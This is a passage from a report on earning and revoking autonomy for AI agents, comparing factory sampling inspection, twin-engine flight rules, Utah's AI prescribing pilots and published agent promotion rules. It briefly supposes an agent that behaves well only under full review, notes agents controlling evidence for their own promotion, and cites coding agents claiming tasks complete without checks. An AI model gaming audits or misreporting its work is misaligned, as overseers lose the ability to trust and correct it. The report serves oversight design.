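| 2% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The outgoing defect rate never averages more than about 2.2%, however bad the line is. Dodge called this ceiling the average outgoing quality limit. As the line gets worse, the inspector finds a defect sooner and then takes longer to see 50 good items in a row. Once the line's defect rate passes about 4%, the extra inspection removes more defects than the line adds.

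Dodge calculated the ceiling for a process in statistical control, which Deming also required for his rule. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, also requires each item to be independent of the others. Lieberman's *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (1953) proved that the plan still guarantees a ceiling without statistical control, but a different one.

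The ceiling can be much higher if the line's quality changes with the level of inspection. If a line makes only good items during full inspection and only defective ones during sampling, with f at 10%, nine defective items pass on average before the inspector picks one. Full inspection then returns, the line makes 50 good items, and sampling resumes. On average, nine defective items get through for every 60 made, or 15%, which is about seven times the ceiling for a stable line.

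A factory has little reason to work this way, but an agent that behaves well only under full review would produce the same pattern. Random checks would still limit the average, provided that the reviewer recognises the harmful fixes in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the limit for such an agent rises to 27%. The limit also applies only to the number of harmful fixes, not the damage they do.

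### Switching between levels of inspection

The second edition of ISO 2859-1 (ISO, 1999) sets out a more elaborate scheme, though ISO, the international standards body, has since drafted a replacement. It is for a buyer who receives a series of deliveries, called lots, and tests a random sample from each. The buyer and supplier agree on the highest average defect rate that is tolerable over a long series. The buyer starts with normal inspection, then switches inspection levels according to the results.

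| Change | Condition in the 1999 edition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | The buyer rejects two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Tightened to a halt | The buyer has rejected five lots in total under tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | A score of at least 30, steady production and the consent of the authority in charge |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails, production becomes irregular, or other conditions warrant it |

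For lots of 2,000 items with an agreed limit of 1% defective, a buyer using normal inspection tests 125 items from each lot and accepts the lot if no more than three are defective. Tightened inspection uses the same sample size but allows only two defective items. Reduced inspection tests only 50 items. If a supplier's true defect rate were 2%, twice the limit, the buyer would reject about 24% of its lots under normal inspection and 46% under tightened inspection.

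In this example, the score rises by three points for each lot whose sample contains at most two defective items, and resets to zero otherwise. A supplier therefore needs ten good lots in a row, or 1,250 tested items, to qualify for reduced inspection. A supplier with a defect rate of 0.5% has a 77% chance of qualifying with its first ten lots, while one with a rate of 2% has a 0.2% chance. This rule separates good suppliers from bad ones far better than a rule of 50 successes in a row does.

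The scheme deliberately requires the buyer to tighten inspection after bad results, but makes any reduction after good results optional and subject to approval. Production must also be steady before inspection is reduced, since a long interruption or a change in the process could make the last ten lots a poor guide to the next. After five rejected lots, the buyer stops testing until the supplier has improved the process, then resumes at the tightened level.

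### Twin-engine aircraft far from an airport

Until 1985, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed the aircraft can fly on one engine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then allowed 120 minutes, raised the maximum to 180 in 1988, and has let some aircraft go further since 2007. Permission for these longer routes, known as ETOPS, depends on how often pilots have to shut down an engine in flight, averaged over the previous 12 months.

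| Permitted distance from an airport | Highest shutdown rate for the world fleet, per 1,000 engine hours | Rate above which an airline must review its operations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 (one in 20,000 hours) | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 (one in 50,000 hours) | 0.03 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 (one in 100,000 hours) | 0.02 |

A manufacturer that relies on service experience normally needs at least 250,000 engine hours with the same combination of aircraft and engine, which is 125,000 flying hours for a twin-engine aircraft. Five shutdowns in that time would be a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours, but the upper 95% confidence bound would be 0.042, so that record alone couldn't show that the true rate meets the 180-minute standard. The FAA also requires the manufacturer to investigate and correct the causes of shutdowns, and airlines must follow the resulting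 maintenance and design instructions. Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, an airline normally needed a year of experience with the aircraft before flying 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before flying 180-minute ones.

Losing both engines is dangerous but far too rare for any airline to measure by counting accidents, so regulators measure how often one engine shuts down. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance that one of the two engines shuts down on an eight-hour flight is about 1 in 3,100. The chance that the other then fails within a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the failures are independent, both engines fail on about one flight in 52 million.

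The FAA restricts work on the same system of both engines during a single maintenance visit, because a mechanic who makes a mistake on one engine may repeat it on the other, and the engines' failures would then not be independent. When such work is unavoidable, a different mechanic must work on each engine or a second qualified person must supervise.

In 2018, however, a low rate of engine shutdowns on ordinary flights turned out to be little evidence that some Boeing 787s could safely fly for hours on one engine. Their Rolls-Royce engines had compressor blades that could crack during long running at high thrust. Engines rarely run that hard for hours when both are working, but one has to if the other stops. The FAA cut the permitted flying time from a diversion airport for these aircraft from as much as 330 minutes to 140.

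Design analysis and testing can also earn permission, even without service experience. Boeing's 777 went through a long programme of both and was approved in 1995 to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, before it had carried a paying passenger. This is a reason to count other evidence alongside an AI agent's track record, especially when a developer releases a new model before the old one has completed enough fixes to establish a record.

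### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has applied earned autonomy to an AI system in a pilot. The company Doctronic runs a chatbot that checks a patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health, and decides whether a renewal is appropriate. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law bar AI programs from handling prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements for the pilot, and the federal drug regulator signalled that it would not intervene.

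Published accounts differ on how much review the system needs before it can act alone. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, puts the threshold at the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, sets it at 250 patients in total.

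| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The contract's drug list has at least nine groups, such as cardiovascular and mental health drugs, so 250 prescriptions in each group would total at least 2,250. By contrast, 250 patients with one renewal each would provide little more than one renewal for each of the about 190 drugs on the list. If none of those patients were harmed, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm would be 1.2%, assuming that the drugs are equally risky.

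To end the first phase, Doctronic's system must reach 250 patients and also show consistent safety, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The contract lists what Doctronic has to measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of these measures, so the state must judge whether the record is good enough.

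Much of the protection comes from what the system may not do. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a treatment or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists the other exclusions:

- controlled substances
- injectable drugs
- drugs that need routine laboratory tests
- short courses of antibiotics

The memorandum also recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for several drugs that stayed on the list. For example, a patient on a blood thinner would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and the case would go to a physician if any answer was worrying.

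#### How far the pilot has got

The pilot went live in January 2026. About three months later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the state knew of no serious safety incidents. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious.

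Some of the 9% of renewals that the physicians disagreed with might have been harmless, since the missing laboratory result could have been normal. But the 91% agreement rate also has weaknesses as evidence of safety. The physicians were Doctronic's own, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook a problem it had failed to ask about. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and reports that the state has started an independent review.

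Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 physicians still had to approve every renewal the system recommended. The pilot had therefore not yet relaxed review. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that by early November the state had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list. The original contract ran for 12 months and let Doctronic request one extension of up to 12 more.

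The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing each decision. That is a good reason for allowing the first phase but not the later ones, in which patients receive drugs before any physician has looked at the case.

The third phase would also be weak at detecting problems. If the system issued 1,000 renewals a month and ten were harmful, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time. Unlike Dodge's plan, the contract has no automatic return to full review when a sample reveals a mistake. The state can change or cancel the pilot at any time, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician, but these safeguards depend on someone noticing a problem and deciding to act.

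A newer Utah pilot sets its review thresholds to suit a smaller risk. Nolla Health's app can prescribe eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they go out, and then spot-checks at least 10% a month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews, which addresses one of the objections to Doctronic's arrangement.

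### How an agent's record compares

All these schemes continue some checking after a good record, even if they check only a sample or the shutdown rate. They also depend on conditions that make the record trustworthy.

| Condition | Factory inspection | ETOPS | Doctronic pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable product | Dodge assumes a constant defect rate; ISO requires steady production | Approval covers one combination of aircraft and engine | The company may update the system during the pilot |
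| Pooled data | One production line or supplier | The world fleet | One company |
| Compulsory reporting | The inspector records every sampled item | Airlines and manufacturers must report to the regulator | Monthly reports under the contract |
| Bounded loss | Usually the cost of one defective item | An aircraft can land on one engine | Riskier drugs are off the list |
| Outside authority | Under ISO, the buyer or another authority | The aviation regulator | The state |

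A repair agent usually has no stable design, since its model, instructions and tools can all change. The Doctronic pilot has the same weakness, because its contract provides for training the AI on clinical outcomes. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, has warned that vendors may make significant changes after adoption without the same scrutiny. A company can do better by keeping the model version constant and tying the record to the combination of model, instructions, tools and type of server, much as the FAA approves a particular engine on a particular aircraft. A new version would then start with less autonomy, or earn its autonomy through tests like those of the 777.

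Vendors hold most of the pooled data. Microsoft's agents have together handled more incidents than most customers could in decades. If 50 companies each had 1,000 clean deletions with the same agent, the upper bound on the rate of harmful deletions would be 0.006% for all of them together, compared with 0.3% for one company. But a total of incidents resolved doesn't show how many fixes did harm or what kinds of fixes they were. A pooled rate would also be a poor guide for a company with unusual servers. ETOPS allows for such differences by monitoring each airline as well as the world fleet.

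Pooling is also misleading if companies don't report their failures. Airlines have to report engine shutdowns, but companies have no comparable general duty to tell an agent's developer, or anyone else, about each harmful fix. Unreported failures distort the bound in the same way as failures that verification misses. A vendor could require reporting as a condition of using the agent and publish the results for each action class, but it still wouldn't learn about damage its customers hadn't discovered.

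Limiting the loss from a failure is the condition that a company can most easily meet on its own. A holding area for deleted files lets people recover from the disk-cleanup agent's mistakes and count them, much as an aircraft's second engine lets people survive and count failures of the first. Like the second engine, the holding area has to be independent of the first failure, so the agent must not be able to empty it.

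It is rarer for an outside authority to decide whether the record justifies dropping review. The company that saves money by dropping it usually makes that decision. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can't decide alone, because the agency that regulates the industry must also join any agreement. A software company has no such agency for its disk cleanups, but it can give the decision to a team that is responsible for lost data rather than for the cost of review, and let that team draw the sample.

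## What should a rule for granting and withdrawing autonomy contain?

A team that can end review of an AI system's fixes needs to agree on a written rule before it knows the results. The rule has to state which fixes the added autonomy covers, how much evidence is enough to grant it, what ends it and who decides. Several companies and researchers have published such rules, and they disagree on most of these points.

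### How the published rules work

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* is a design for customers who build agents on Amazon's cloud. It gives each agent a score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions and five weighted measures:

- accuracy (25%): whether the agent completed its tasks correctly
- safety (20%): whether it kept to its permitted tools and limits
- consistency (20%): whether it used its tools in the usual pattern
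- compliance (20%): whether it reasoned before acting and followed its guardrails
- efficiency (15%): whether it avoided needless retries and waste

Every agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, however well it did in testing.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with a person's approval for high-risk actions |
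| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with unusual actions flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

Promotion takes longer than demotion. To enter a tier, an agent must keep its score at least five points above the bottom of the tier's range throughout the window of 50 actions. It loses the tier as soon as its score falls to the bottom of the range. The five-point gap stops an agent near a boundary from moving up and down repeatedly. An agent also moves down immediately if its safety score drops below a separate minimum or the system detects hostile instructions in its input, however high its total score is.

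AWS adds two sources of evidence. The system mixes planted test cases into a small share of real traffic and compares the tools the agent used with the ones it should have used. Operators' rejections also cap the safety score. If operators reject 30% of proposed actions, the safety score can be at most 70.

The cap on the safety score takes harmful proposals into account, which a log of executed fixes would miss, but it has little effect because safety is only a fifth of the total score. If operators reject 20% of an agent's proposals, its safety score is at most 80, which lowers the total by only four points. With full marks elsewhere, the agent scores 96, enough to enter the top tier. Such an agent would probably lose points for accuracy too, and a customer could set the minimum safety score high enough to block its promotion. But the cap also stops working after promotion, because actions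 in the top tier don't go to operators for approval and there are no rejections to count.

AIP's *Agent Graduation Ladder* describes an open-source control system for agents that manage clusters of servers. At first, an agent only submits requests, which engineers grade but the system does not carry out. The agent's accuracy is the share of its last 50 graded requests with a correct diagnosis, counting partly correct ones as half. By default, the agent no longer needs human approval once it has reached 92% accuracy and executed 50 actions.

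AIP keeps approvals separate from grades. An on-call engineer may approve a change at two in the morning because the alert is real, and a colleague may grade the diagnosis days later without that pressure. Only the grade affects the agent's accuracy figure. But a tired engineer's approval can still bring the agent closer to promotion, because it lets an action go ahead and count towards the 50 executions.

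Weber and Taneja promote an agent on one skill at a time. They divide its outputs into separate windows of equal size and calculate the correction rate for each:

ρ = outputs that a person corrected / all outputs in the window.

Promotion requires all of the following:

1. ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. ρ is no higher than a fixed limit.
3. If a validated automatic scorer exists, enough outputs reach its pass mark.
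4. A person has recorded an authorisation.

The system automatically demotes the agent if ρ rises above a second limit or the requests become too unlike the earlier ones. To regain its autonomy, the agent must meet every condition again, including a new authorisation. Weber and Taneja let the user choose the window size and the limits.

Their first condition, that the correction rate must fall, prevents the promotion of an agent that nobody has ever corrected, because its rate can't fall below zero. An agent with a constant 2% correction rate also has a 35% chance of seeming to improve by luck from one window of 50 outputs to the next. The condition may suit an agent that is still learning from its corrections, but for one that stays the same, only the level of the rate matters.

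Under Google's rule, an agent earns a lasting permission through statistically significant success on incidents that experts have verified. Even then, Actus can send a risky request back to an engineer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues apply the same capacity checks and rate limits whether a person or an agent makes the request. They do not publish the success rate an agent has to reach.

PagerDuty sets its thresholds by group. A model classifies each code change twice, first from the agent's plan and then from the finished code. The second classification can catch a small configuration change that has become riskier. Any change that no policy covers goes to a person.

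PagerDuty's engineering leaders also decide when to withdraw autonomy. They may withdraw it because results are poor, or because a major launch is coming and the company wants fewer risks for a week. Each threshold is set for a particular reliability target, so a stricter target requires a new threshold.

| Rule | What earns autonomy | Evidence | After a change to the agent | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
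| AWS | The whole agent | Score over 50 actions | Tests before release | Automatic |
| AIP | The whole agent, with a ceiling for each resource | 50 grades and 50 executions | No test; accuracy has to fall first | Automatic |
| Weber and Taneja | One skill | Correction rate | Quality check on model updates | Automatic |
| Papapanagiotou and colleagues | Specific cases | Success on expert-verified incidents | Nightly tests before releases | Automatic for one request; engineers can revoke all |
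| PagerDuty | A group of changes | Approval rate | Not specified | Leaders decide |

None of these rules comes with figures on how often agents did harm after promotion, so for now the rules can be compared only by their logic and arithmetic. AWS describes a design, and AIP illustrates its ladder with an invented agent. Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of answers, not the results of promotions. Google's agent has handled thousands of incidents, but Google has not published the agent's error rate when it acts alone. PagerDuty's system was not yet making merge decisions in July 2026.

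### One score for many kinds of fix

A single score for the whole agent can hide a dangerous action class. Suppose that 12 of the disk-cleanup agent's 20 rejected proposals concerned temporary files and 8 concerned database backups. Reviewers approved 950 deletions of temporary files and 30 of backups, so the agent made 962 proposals for temporary files and 38 for backups. The harmful-proposal rate is 1.2% for temporary files and 21% for backups, but only 2% overall.

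AIP tries to solve this by having an administrator set a ceiling on autonomy for each resource, while each agent has a single accuracy figure. The justification is that an agent that diagnoses a fault with 90% accuracy is equally accurate on test and production servers, but its accuracy could differ because production servers may have different files and a different load. AIP lets agents label their requests by type so that it can calculate accuracy for each type in future.

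A narrow class needs its own evidence, and 50 entries are rarely enough. An agent can meet AIP's 92% standard with four wrong diagnoses out of 50, and its true error rate could then be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. Adding servers costs money but is easy to undo, so that rate may be acceptable for a proposal to add them, though it would be far too high for deleting backups.

The rule also has to define what counts as a success. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) studied 45 work sessions in which a developer used a coding agent. The agent marked 322 items on its to-do lists as complete after editing code. For 186 (58%), no check ran between the edit and the claim of completion. A log based only on the agent's claims would have counted all 322 as successes.

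Khan and K S propose that an agent should coordinate several others only when at least 95% of its completed claims have been checked. The sessions they studied came from one developer, who may have tested some changes by hand, so their 58% figure is not an industry average. Their software detected whether a check had run, but not whether the change passed. A rule for granting more autonomy should require a passing result timestamped after the last edit.

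### A limit that no record can raise

None of the five rules weights failures by the damage they did. AWS's safety floor comes closest, but its safety measure counts broken limits and hostile inputs. If the disk-cleanup agent used a permitted command to delete the accounting program's file, it would break no limit, and the deletion would count as an accuracy error even if the file was the only copy.

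A fixed ceiling deals with severe failures more directly. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, let an agent's permissions grow with evidence, but only up to a boundary that the user set at the start. If B is the set of effects the user has allowed and P is the set that the system now proposes to allow, the agent gets only what is in both:

active permissions = P ∩ B.

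The agent's permissions can shrink at any time. They can grow again if the evidence meets conditions agreed in advance, but only a new decision by the user can enlarge the boundary B. Zhang and Zhang want this boundary because much of the evidence comes from the agent's own work. For example, an agent that writes its own tests partly controls the evidence for its promotion.

For the disk-cleanup agent, B could include moving files to a holding area and exclude deleting backups. After 10,000 clean deletions, the agent still could not delete a backup. The company could change B later and might look at the record when it did, as the administrator does in AIP's example after six months. But a person who knows what the backups are worth would make that decision separately, and no score would trigger it.

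Zhang and Zhang prove that no effect can exceed the user's limits if a monitor outside the agent's control checks every action and correctly predicts what that action could do. But if a command described as "move" erases the original before the copy is complete, the monitor will mispredict its effect and approve a loss that those limits were meant to prevent.

### When the agent or its task changes

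A second condition determines whether the old permission still applies. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make it outdated.

| Kind of change | Example for the disk-cleanup agent |
|---|---|
| How the agent decides | A new model, new instructions or new stored corrections |
| What it can reach | A new tool or a password for more servers |
| Who does the work | The agent hands part of the search to a second agent |
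| Stage of the task | It moves from listing old files to removing them |
| What it trusts | Text from a log file becomes a standing instruction |
| What protects against mistakes | Somebody switches off the holding area |

Not every change to the agent should end its permission, so the company has to decide in advance which ones do. If any change to its software or memory ended the permission, correcting a spelling mistake would be enough, but if only a change to its list of tools did, the agent would keep the permission even after the company replaced its model. Deciding this is hardest for an agent like Weber and Taneja's, whose memory changes with every correction.

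*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes recalculating an agent's permissions whenever the evidence behind them may no longer apply. It distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. For example, if an agent passed a test and now runs on a different model, the result is still a valid record of that test but no longer applies to the agent.

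Shajari tested the idea with a trading agent and a simulated broker. In normal markets, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself, below its owner's ceiling of $30,000. When the market entered a state in which nobody had evaluated the agent, the system cut the limit to $1,000, ended live trading and allowed the agent only to propose simulated orders. It restored the earlier permissions when the market returned to normal. Changing the colours of a dashboard did not affect the permissions, as intended.

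The agent's permissions depended on both the evidence and how much risk someone chose to accept. Given the same evidence, a more tolerant policy allowed the agent to keep trading live in the unfamiliar market, with orders of up to $5,000.

Another test covered outdated approvals. The system approved an order, the agent's permissions then shrank, and the system refused the order before it reached the broker. A disk-cleanup agent needs the same protection. If it queues 500 deletions at 11:00 and loses its autonomy at 11:05, any deletions still in the queue should not go ahead. AIP lets requests already in progress finish after a demotion. This makes sense for a half-finished change, since stopping partway may be worse than either the old state or the new one, but not for deletions that haven't started.

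These tests show that Shajari's software followed the rules he had given it, but not that the rules prevent harm. The tests included only changes that somebody had listed as relevant, and they covered losing and regaining permissions but not gradual promotion from a low starting level.

AWS's design retests an agent whenever its prompt, configuration or tools change. The new version runs on cases with known answers, including attempts to trick it, and a single forbidden tool call stops the release. This is much safer than waiting for results to get worse. Suppose a new model lowers an agent's accuracy from 93% to 80% under AIP's rule. The average over the last 50 grades would fall below the demotion limit of 90% only after about 12 more grades, and engineers may give those grades days after the actions.

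### What wrongful demotion costs

Automatic demotion is fast, but it sometimes demotes an agent because of bad luck. Under AIP's default settings, an agent loses the right to act without approval when its accuracy over 50 grades drops below 90%, which takes six errors. An agent whose true accuracy is a steady 93% will make at least six errors in about 13% of 50-grade windows. It would then need human approval again even though its true accuracy hadn't changed.

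Each time autonomy is withdrawn by mistake, review and delay return. This may happen at the worst time, because an outage produces unusual requests and extra failures that can trigger a false alarm. If false alarms are frequent, engineers could start restoring the agent's autonomy without looking into the cause.

Zhang and Zhang propose measuring how often harmless changes suspend a permission and how often users have to grant it again, but have not yet done so. Until such figures exist, the choice between automatic demotion and a decision by people should depend on how much harm a delay in demotion could do. The system should suspend the agent first and let people investigate afterwards if the next bad fix could erase a customer's only records, but the company can wait for more evidence if it would only take ten minutes to restore a file.

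Google's control program can lower the agent's autonomy for a single risky request. This takes less work than demoting the whole class, because it adds only one review, and the agent keeps its permission for other requests. But it works only for risks that the program can recognise before the action, so the company also needs a way to demote the whole class.

### Who may authorise the change, and who answers for harm

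The agent must not be able to promote itself, and it shouldn't select the evidence for its promotion or edit the rule. In AIP, only a cluster administrator can change the ceiling on a resource, and Weber and Taneja require a recorded human authorisation for every promotion. The authorisation record should name the person, the action class, the evidence and the expiry date. This record matters more once review has ended, because the person who granted the permission is then the only one who made any decision about the agent's action. AIP's log has a field for the person who approved each action, but it is empty for automatic approvals.

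In the European Union, the law may limit how much autonomy a company can give an AI system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. Khan and K S summarise this oversight as including the ability to understand a system's outputs, decide not to use them, and intervene in the system's operation or stop it. The people overseeing the system must also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

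The article does not generally require a person to approve every action, so a company could end individual approvals and still comply, as long as it had people who could follow what the agent is doing and stop it in time. The duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 at the earliest. An ordinary disk-cleanup agent would probably not be high-risk, but an agent that serves as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure could be.

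On 22 January 2026, Singapore's government published best-practice guidance written specifically for AI agents, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The current text is version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, issued on 20 May and updated on 5 June.

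FutureCIO reports that the framework advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data in advance, and to define the important points at which a person must approve the agent's actions. The May version added case studies, including some on other companies' agents and on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The law firm Rajah & Tann, which contributed to the update, stresses that humans remain ultimately accountable.

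A promotion under this framework changes what people do, but not who is responsible. For the disk-cleanup agent, the company could require approval for each extension of the action class instead of each deletion. The manager who approves the extension would answer for the deletions that follow. Whether the company or the agent's vendor must pay for a lost file is a separate question that usually depends on their contract and national law.

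### A rule for the disk-cleanup agent

#### Defining the class and the limit

The first class of actions should be one in which mistakes are easy to undo. The company lets the agent move log and temporary files that are at least 90 days old and stored on its application servers to a holding area that the agent can't empty. The files stay there for four months, long enough for a program that runs quarterly to reveal that one is missing. This permission applies only to the current combination of model, instructions and tools, and it excludes backups and database servers.

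Most of the work also falls into this class. PagerDuty chose its first candidates partly by multiplying the time each kind of task takes by how often it occurs. In the disk-cleanup trial, 962 of the 1,000 proposals concerned temporary files, so ending their review would save nearly all of the reviewers' time.

The company sets the tolerable rate of harmful proposals by comparing the loss from one with the cost of a review. Restoring a file usually costs $50, but the company assumes $200 because some cases may cost more. If a review costs $10 and catches every harmful proposal, reviewing breaks even when $10 / $200, or 5%, of proposals are harmful, so the company adopts 5% as its limit.

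#### Counting harmful proposals

The company waits three months after the trial so that delayed damage has time to appear. It then counts the harmful proposals, including those that reviewers stopped. It finds 12 among 962 proposals, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful proposals at 2.0%.

This figure doesn't yet account for mistakes that reviewers missed. They caught 80% of the planted mistakes in the earlier test, but their true catch rate could have been as low as 66%. Dividing 2.0% by 0.66 gives a cautious estimate of about 3%, which is below the limit, so the class qualifies.

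The system's record on database backups falls far short of what autonomy would require. Reviewers rejected 8 of its 38 proposals, or 21%, while the tolerable rate is 1 in 10,000 because losing an only copy would cost $100,000.

The manager accountable for any lost data signs a permission for the agent's next 1,000 deletions, at no more than 50 an hour. The permission then expires unless she renews it. If anyone reports a file that can't be restored, the system suspends the agent, whatever its failure rate.

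#### Auditing a sample

After promotion, the company audits a random sample. The team that answers for lost data draws it, and the agent doesn't know which deletions the team will examine. A 5% audit of 1,000 fixes covers 50 of them. If f is the failure rate and the auditors recognise every harmful deletion they see, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Deletions audited | Chance of finding a failure at a 2% rate | Chance at a 0.2% rate | Upper bound if the audit finds none |
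|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 98% | 33% | 1.5% |

At a failure rate of 2%, the 5% audit has a 64% chance of including at least one failure, and at 0.2% the chance is under 10%. Finding no failures would not confirm that the agent is within the company's limit, because 50 clean deletions are compatible with a failure rate of 5.8%. The company therefore audits 200 deletions, which costs $2,000 instead of the $10,000 for a full review.

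The rule must also specify how many failures end the permission. The best estimate of the agent's harmful-proposal rate is about 1.6%, after allowing for mistakes that reviewers missed. At that rate, 200 audited deletions have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. A rule that demotes after the first failure would therefore almost always demote an agent that is well within the limit.

| Harmful deletions that trigger demotion | Chance of demotion at a 1.6% rate | Chance at a 5% rate |
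|---|---|---|
| 1 or more in 200 | 96% | More than 99.9% |
| 7 or more in 200 | 4% | 88% |

The company chooses seven. If it wrongly demoted the agent, full review of the next 1,000 proposals would cost $8,000 more than the audit. The review would prevent at most 16 harmful deletions, worth $3,200 even at $200 each, so the mistake would waste at least $4,800. To avoid that mistake, the company accepts a 12% chance of missing an agent that has reached the 5% limit, which it can do only because the files can be restored.

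Random audits are a poor way to find rarer failures. If 0.2% of deletions are harmful, the company would need to audit about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful one, which is more deletions than the permission allows. The holding area is more useful because it covers every deletion, though it may take several months to reveal a harmful one.

#### Expiry

The permission lapses if the company changes the agent's model, instructions or tools, moves it to another kind of server, or alters the holding area. The new version first runs on copies of the old cases, including the 20 proposals that reviewers rejected. If it passes, people review its next 200 real proposals. If four or fewer are harmful, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful proposals is below 5%, provided that the reviewers catch them all. An agent with a true rate of 1.6% has a 78% chance of passing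 this review.

At about 38 proposals a week, this takes a little over five weeks. If the vendor replaced the model every month, the agent would never get out of review. Before it starts, the company should therefore make sure it can keep one version for at least as long as the permission lasts, which is six months at this pace.
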